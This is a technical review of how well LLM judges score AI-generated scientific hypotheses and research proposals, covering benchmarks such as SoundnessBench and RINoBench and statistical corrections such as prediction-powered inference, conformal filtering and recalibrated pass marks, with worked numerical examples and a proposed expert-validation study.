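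Two of the judges also rated the AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the authors' hypotheses 4.36. The scientists didn't rate their own hypotheses, so the survey can't show whether Gemini was wrong. The blinded reviewers in the 2024 study also rated AI ideas as more novel, but by a much smaller margin.

The title refers to the LLMs' hypotheses as well as their ratings. In just 0.8 per cent of papers, human authors proposed that an expected effect was absent, and every LLM did so even less often. A system that combines one of these LLMs with a lenient judge will tend to propose effects and then approve them. GPT-4o-mini showed the tendency to propose effects in TruthHypo, where it claimed links between many unrelated pairs.

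### A judge trained on the scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues used the ratings to train a reward model, which learns to give higher scores to the hypotheses that people prefer. They started from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, and trained it on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. The model gives each hypothesis a score r, and the scores predict the scientist's choice:

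P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability is 0.5 if the scores are equal and about 0.73 if A scores one point more than B. An extra training term pushes the scores further apart when the scientist's own ratings differed more.

After training on expert ratings, the version for biology agreed with the scientist on 69 per cent of held-back pairs for novelty, 67 per cent for probability and 62 per cent for feasibility. The best of the existing reward models scored 49, 55 and 53 per cent across all fields.

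The paper also concludes that the model exceeds agreement between human reviewers, which it puts at 61 per cent. That figure comes from conference submissions rather than the survey. The researchers took two papers and checked whether two pairs of reviewers ranked them in the same order. Each pair had one reviewer per paper, so a single lenient reviewer could reverse the ranking. In the survey, the same scientist rated both hypotheses, which removes that source of noise. A fairer benchmark would be how often two scientists agree about the same pair of hypotheses.

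The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding two points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. The model can therefore learn which of five hypotheses a scientist would like best without learning whether any of them is good.

### Unsound proposals that LLMs approve

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs can recognise an unsound research plan. A plan is sound if its experiments can properly test the hypothesis and support the intended conclusions. The researchers took papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and had an LLM extract each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results. They used the conference reviewers' soundness scores as labels and dropped papers with middling scores or too much disagreement between reviewers. This left 1,099 proposals, 641 labelled sound and 458 unsound.

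They checked each extract against the original paper with a method much like KnowHD's and kept it if at least 70 per cent of its claims passed, so some proposals may contain details that weren't in the paper.

Twelve LLMs approved an average of 91.8 per cent of the sound proposals and 74.0 per cent of the unsound ones, a gap of 17.8 percentage points. When a stricter prompt told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, they approved 36.2 per cent of the sound proposals and 19.9 per cent of the unsound ones, a gap of 16.3 points. On average, the LLMs approved fewer proposals with the stricter prompt but were no better at distinguishing sound proposals from unsound ones.

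The models differed a lot. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 approved 35 per cent of the unsound proposals and 75 per cent of the sound ones, but with the strict prompt it rejected every proposal. The strict prompt worked better for Claude Opus 4.6, cutting its approval of unsound proposals from 72 to 28 per cent while it still approved 66 per cent of the sound ones.

The conference reviewers had read the full papers, including the results, so their labels might be unfair to a judge that saw only the plan. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, without seeing the reviewers' labels. Among these 327 proposals, the LLMs approved 64.8 per cent of those the researchers considered unsound and 65.3 per cent of those the reviewers had considered unsound, so changing the labels made almost no difference.

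The published rates are enough to work out how the experts' verdicts compare with the reviewers' labels:

| | Reviewers: sound | Reviewers: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: sound | 69 | 17 | 86 |
| Experts: unsound | 50 | 191 | 241 |
| Total | 119 | 208 | 327 |

The experts and the reviewers agreed on 260 proposals, or 80 per cent, with a kappa of about 0.53. The experts were stricter, perhaps because good results had reassured the reviewers about some of the plans.

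At these error rates, an average LLM with the ordinary prompt would approve about 234 of the 327 proposals, and the experts would consider two-thirds of those unsound. With the strict prompt, it would approve about 64, and the experts would still consider more than half of those unsound. Only one expert judged each proposal, so some of the LLMs' apparent errors may be the expert's mistakes, but random mistakes by the experts wouldn't explain such a strong tendency to approve proposals.

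Looking up earlier research didn't solve the problem. ScholarEval, a judge that searches the literature and scores soundness from 0 to 10, approved every proposal in the test when the pass mark was 6. With a pass mark of 8, it approved 73 per cent of the sound proposals and 66 per cent of the unsound ones.

LLMs can notice gross errors. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measures in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 to 1 per cent. The subtler flaws in real proposals are harder to spot, though models newer than these twelve may be better at it.

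### How a judge can rank well and still approve too much

*IdeaScientist* reports more favourable results for LLM judges. On the 50 proposals that two experts scored, the three best LLM judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59, while the two experts correlated with each other at 0.56. A third expert of the same quality would be expected to correlate with that average at about 0.63, so the LLM judges were slightly worse than an expert. The paper concludes that they are a reasonable substitute.

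This result is compatible with the high approval rates in *SoundnessBench*, because a correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores. If X is the judge's score, Y is the expert's, a is any number and b is any positive number, then:

correlation(a + bX, Y) = correlation(X, Y)

To see how much the level matters, suppose the experts' and judge's scores are normally distributed with the same spread and correlate at 0.55. The experts accept the half of the proposals they score highest, and the same pass mark applies to the judge's scores.

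| Level of the judge's scores | Approved, among proposals experts reject | Approved, among proposals experts accept |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the experts' | 31% | 69% |
| One standard deviation too high | 74% | 95% |
| One standard deviation too low | 5% | 26% |

The correlation is 0.55 in every row. A judge that ranks proposals about as well as the judges in *IdeaScientist* could therefore approve as many bad proposals as the average LLM in *SoundnessBench*, because its scores are too high. Correlations can't show whether the scores in *IdeaScientist* were too high.

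A constant error like this matters when a laboratory funds everything above a pass mark, but the error may not be constant. In *IdeaScientist*, each LLM judge's scores had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.78 with the average of the other four LLM judges. Even the best judges' scores correlated less closely with the experts' average. This is partly because an average of four judges is less noisy than an average of two experts, but shared preferences among LLMs could also contribute. Si and colleagues warned in 2024 that an LLM judge may be more consistent than people because it relies on features that have little to do with an idea's quality.

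### Human-like reasons with the wrong score

A judge's written explanation is not a reliable sign that its score is right. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduces RINoBench, a set of 1,381 research ideas from ICLR submissions, each with a novelty score from 1 to 5 based on the conference reviews. Seven LLMs scored 277 of the ideas and explained their scores. The explanations covered 86 to 90 per cent of the reviewers' points about what earlier work had already done.

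The models' novelty scores were much worse. The best model, GPT-5, had an average F1 of 17.2 out of 100 across the five levels of novelty. No model identified any of the 15 ideas that the reviewers had considered "not novel". The models' scores were off by about one point on average, while giving every idea a 3 would have been off by only 0.86 points, less than any of the models.

The similarity between the models' reasons and the reviewers' is less certain than the errors in the scores, because one LLM combined the reviewers' comments into a single explanation for each idea and another judged whether the models' arguments matched it.

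## Correcting a score with a sample of expert ratings

An LLM judge can rank proposals almost as well as an expert and still approve most of the bad ones. A laboratory can't ask specialists to read thousands of hypotheses, but it may be able to get expert ratings for a hundred or so. It can use those ratings to rewrite the judge's instructions, move the pass mark, correct the average score, or remove the claims most likely to be wrong. All four methods depend on the rated sample being similar to the hypotheses the laboratory scores next.

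### Rewriting the judge's instructions

The clearest step-by-step test comes from audio rather than science. In *MISHAP-Bench*, Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) asked AI models misleading questions about clips of music, speech and other sounds. An LLM judge then decided whether each answer was grounded. For example, if the clip was a piano solo and the question was about the violinist's technique, a grounded answer would not describe a violinist.

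Seven graduate researchers labelled 1,000 answers, and the team used these labels to improve the judge one step at a time. Adding a short rubric for each question, stating what would and would not count as grounded, increased agreement the most. Six examples with human labels increased it further, web search made little difference, and rewriting the instructions clearly increased it again. The final judge agreed with the human labels 90.1 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.797. The humans agreed with each other 4.2 percentage points more often, with a kappa 0.08 higher.

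These figures are probably too favourable, because the team measured agreement on the same answers it had used to revise the rubrics and instructions. The researchers could also see the rubric while labelling, so some of the agreement may come from the researchers and the judge following the same text. The result for web search may not carry over to hypotheses, because the judge could search the web only on questions about outside knowledge, and KnowHD's scores changed greatly with the sources it searched.

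A rubric for the gout-drug hypothesis might allow "slows" only with a test in kidney tissue or in animals with scarred kidneys, and allow "might slow" at most for results from liver and lung. Bao and colleagues trained a judge from scratch on thousands of scientists' ratings. A hundred ratings are too few for that, but they can show where the judge's instructions are too lenient.

### Moving the pass mark

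If a judge's scores are all too high by the same amount, raising the pass mark by that amount cancels the error. This requires a graded score, because a checker that returns only 1 or 0 for a claim has no pass mark to raise.

*HyGRAIL* uses a separate set of labelled candidates to set its cut-off for accepting possible links in a materials-science graph, such as those between a material and an application. A small graph model scores every candidate link and passes the unclear ones to an LLM, which answers yes or no and gives its confidence. HyGRAIL accepts a reviewed link only if the answer is yes and the confidence reaches the cut-off. It chooses the cut-off that gives the best F1 on the labelled set.

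The best F1 on the test set was 0.429, and the system found 35 per cent of the real links. These figures imply that about 55 per cent of the links it accepted were real, compared with about 5 per cent of all candidates. That is a large improvement, but the result seems to come from only one of the seven types of link in the test. The figures match 27 real links among 49 accepted, out of 77 to be found, and only one type had 77 real examples.

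The method was also unstable. With the same graph model and Ministral-3B as the reviewer, HyGRAIL found 9 per cent of the real links when templates turned the graph evidence into sentences. When an LLM wrote up the evidence instead, HyGRAIL found 97 per cent, but only because it accepted nearly every candidate. If these results also come from that one type of link, the labelled set contained only 38 real examples, and a few of them could have moved the cut-off a long way.

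HyGRAIL's labels came from the graph, not from experts, so they share TruthHypo's problem with undiscovered links. A laboratory would need expert labels, and the pass mark with the best F1 might not suit it. If testing a bad hypothesis is far worse than missing a good one, the pass mark should be higher.

### Correcting an average

Prediction-powered inference estimates the average rating that experts would give a whole batch. It uses automated scores for the batch and expert ratings for a random sample of similar claims:

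corrected average = average score of unrated claims − (average score of rated claims − average expert rating)

Suppose 1,000 unrated claims have an average automated support score of 0.82. Blinded experts rate another 100 claims. On those 100, the automated average is 0.80 and the expert average is 0.62. The automated average is 0.18 higher, so the corrected average for the 1,000 unrated claims is 0.82 − 0.18, or 0.64.

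The uncertainty has two sources, the scores of the unrated claims and the differences between scores and expert ratings in the sample. If their standard deviations are 0.38 and 0.45, then:

standard error = √(0.38² / 1,000 + 0.45² / 100) ≈ 0.047

95 per cent interval = 0.64 ± 1.96 × 0.047, or about 0.55 to 0.73

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 expert ratings. Scoring a million more claims would narrow the interval only from ±0.091 to ±0.088, while 100 more expert ratings would narrow it to ±0.067.

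The automated scores add little precision here. If the experts pass or fail each claim, their 100 ratings alone give 0.62 ± 0.095, so adding the 1,000 automated scores narrows the interval about as much as nine extra expert ratings would. PPI++, a refinement of the method, gives the scores less weight when they predict the experts poorly. In this example the best weight is a little over half, which narrows the interval to about ±0.084, equivalent to about 27 extra ratings rather than nine. The correction mainly removes the bias in the 0.82, and it saves a laboratory much expert time only if the checker already predicts expert ratings well.

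*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared prediction-powered inference with an older correction based on how often a judge wrongly passes and wrongly rejects items. It proved that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates in large samples, and in its simulations the method also had less bias. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) labelled 5 per cent of the items to rank language models, and its intervals contained the true value between 89 and 95 per cent of the time on three sets of exam and competition questions.

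*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 labelled items, partly because earlier work found that the method can do worse than the labels alone when there are very few labels. In the example, 15 ratings would give an interval of about ±0.23, which is too wide for most purposes.

The method also assumes that the rated claims are independent and randomly sampled. Claims from one hypothesis often share papers and mistakes, so 100 claims from 20 hypotheses contain less information than 100 claims from 100 hypotheses. An interval that accounts for this would be wider.

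### Why individual scores stay wrong

Subtracting 0.18 from every score would correct the average but leave most individual scores wrong. For example, the 100 rated claims might be 80 premises and 20 new links, and the checker might be much too lenient about the links.

| | Claims | Average overrating | After subtracting 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | 80 | 0.05 | −0.13 |
| New links | 20 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
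| All claims | 100 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The corrected scores now underrate the premises and still greatly overrate the links, which matter most in a hypothesis. The correction also leaves the ranking unchanged, so a laboratory that tests the ten highest-scoring hypotheses would test the same ten as before. Padding a hypothesis with background facts would still raise its rank.

A laboratory could instead replace each score with the share of claims at that score that the experts supported. That would improve calibration, but two claims with the same original score would still get the same new score, even if only one had any evidence.

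### Filtering out doubtful claims

Conformal filtering deletes individual claims with low scores. The cut-off is set to keep the risk of leaving an unsupported claim below a chosen level. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) introduced the method, which starts from a set of texts whose claims are already labelled.

For each labelled text, the method finds the lowest cut-off at which every remaining claim is supported. Suppose the four premises of the gout-drug hypothesis score 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.60, the new link scores 0.75, and experts support only the premises. The cut-off must then be just above 0.75, which also deletes the premise that scored 0.60, even though experts support it.

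The method sorts the cut-offs from all n labelled texts and picks the one in position k:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here α is the acceptable error rate. With 99 labelled hypotheses and an α of 0.10, k is 90, so the method uses the 90th smallest cut-off for all new hypotheses. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) gives the resulting guarantee:

P(at least one remaining claim is unsupported) ≤ α

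The guarantee requires exchangeability, which roughly means that the new texts behave like further random draws from the same source as the labelled ones. The guarantee also applies to the average over all texts. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that it may not hold for every topic, so a filter could meet its target overall while missing it on texts about kidney disease.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the method on general-knowledge questions, with several rounds of searching for each answer. They used two LLMs and three question sets. With a target of 95 per cent, 95.8 to 97.2 per cent of the filtered answers had no unsupported claims, compared with 55.6 to 76.0 per cent before filtering.

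The filter kept only 4 to 31 per cent of the claims, and in the worst case it left 90.3 per cent of the answers empty. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claims, so all the failures must come from the remaining 9.7 per cent. The published range implies that roughly 29 to 43 per cent of those answers still contained an unsupported claim, which puts their reliability far below 95 per cent.

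Part of the loss comes from the small sample. Each run had 30 labelled questions, so at a 95 per cent target k is 30, and the single worst question set the cut-off. With fewer than 19 labelled questions, no cut-off would meet that target and the filter would have to delete everything. The LLM that wrote the answers, rather than an expert, also decided which claims were supported.

A filter that required entailment would delete every new link a hypothesis proposes, so it makes more sense to filter only the premises and rate the link separately. Deleting a premise can still leave the link without its basis. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this kind of problem with a version of filtering that aims to keep the remaining claims coherent as well as factual.

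### When the sample no longer matches

A correction can fail when the laboratory changes the model that writes the hypotheses. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy in biology was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table gives the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

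| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Percentage points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error-rate correction, with one model's labels used for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, with labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the estimate much worse because the judge's error rates differed between the models. Fiedler measures judge quality by J, the share of correct answers that the judge passes plus the share of wrong answers that it rejects, minus 1. A J of 0 means the judge passes wrong answers as often as correct ones, and a J of 1 means it makes no errors. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The older correction divides by J, so at 0.1 it turns an error of 2 points into one of 20. Using separate labels for each model identified the better model, but the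 interval still missed the true value.

Conformal filtering has the same weakness. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set the cut-off with labelled claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered text from other models. The share of outputs without errors could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. It also fell sharply when the team replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the labelled set brought the share back to the target, but left many more outputs empty.

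A correction can also become inaccurate when the field or search system changes. A correction based on cancer papers may not suit a field where enzymes have several names, because the checker will miss more evidence there. If a better search then finds that evidence, subtracting the amount by which the checker used to overrate hypotheses could make their scores too low.

Selecting hypotheses for their high scores breaks the match even when nothing else changes. A high score partly reflects real support and partly a lucky error, and choosing the top score favours both. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the expected overstatement when random error affects the choice:

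overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is how many standard deviations above the average the best candidate is expected to score. For the best of ten candidates with normally distributed scores, κ is about 1.5. If σ is 0.10 and half the variance is real, the best hypothesis will score about 0.15 above the average, but its real support will be only about 0.08 above the average. Any overrating that affects the whole batch adds to this gap.

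A good overall correlation doesn't guarantee that a score will select the best answers either. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. The scores' correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the top-scoring answer gave 21 per cent of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help to choose between answers to the same prompt.

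Ties were part of the problem, since GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in about two-thirds of the pairs. When it compared two answers directly, the figure rose from 21 to 61 per cent, although the test included some very easy pairs. A laboratory that uses a score to pick the best of five hypotheses about one gene should therefore check how well the score ranks hypotheses about the same gene.

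### A validation study for hypothesis scores

Suppose a system has written 1,000 hypotheses about kidney disease, and a laboratory can afford expert reviews of 200. The laboratory should first split each hypothesis into its premises and the new link it proposes. Experts rate each premise as supported, partly supported or unsupported by its cited source. They then rate whether the link is worded more strongly than the premises justify. The laboratory should decide beforehand how partial support counts and which combination of ratings makes a hypothesis adequately supported.

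The experts should not see the automated score, the name of the system, the prompt or one another's ratings, but they need the evidence the system had when it wrote the hypothesis. Putting the hypotheses in a common format would remove headings that reveal the prompt. After recording their first ratings, the experts could search for other papers and rate the hypothesis again. Changes in their ratings would show how often the system had missed relevant evidence.

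A second expert should rate at least a quarter of the hypotheses, so that the laboratory can compare how well the checker agrees with experts and how well experts agree with each other. The laboratory should use a separate sample if it also wants to revise the rubric or choose a pass mark. It needs new ratings whenever it changes the generating model, the search system or the field.

The laboratory should draw hypotheses at random from each score band so that the sample includes enough low-scoring ones. In this invented example, it reviews extra hypotheses from the top band because it plans to test only those that score at least 0.9.

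| Automated score | Hypotheses written | Reviewed | Adequately supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 150 | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 400 | 40 | 22 (55%) |
| 0.9 or above | 400 | 80 | 60 (75%) |

The experts found adequate support for 98 of the 200 hypotheses, or 49 per cent, but this understates the figure for the full batch because low-scoring hypotheses are overrepresented in the sample. Weighting each score band by its number of hypotheses in the full batch gives 57 per cent.

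The laboratory should report wrong passes and wrong rejections separately, each with a confidence interval. With a pass mark of 0.9, about 100 of the 400 hypotheses that pass would lack adequate support, and the checker would reject about 270 of the 570 that have adequate support. Lowering the pass mark to 0.7 would pass about 220 of those 270, but would also pass about 180 more hypotheses without adequate support.
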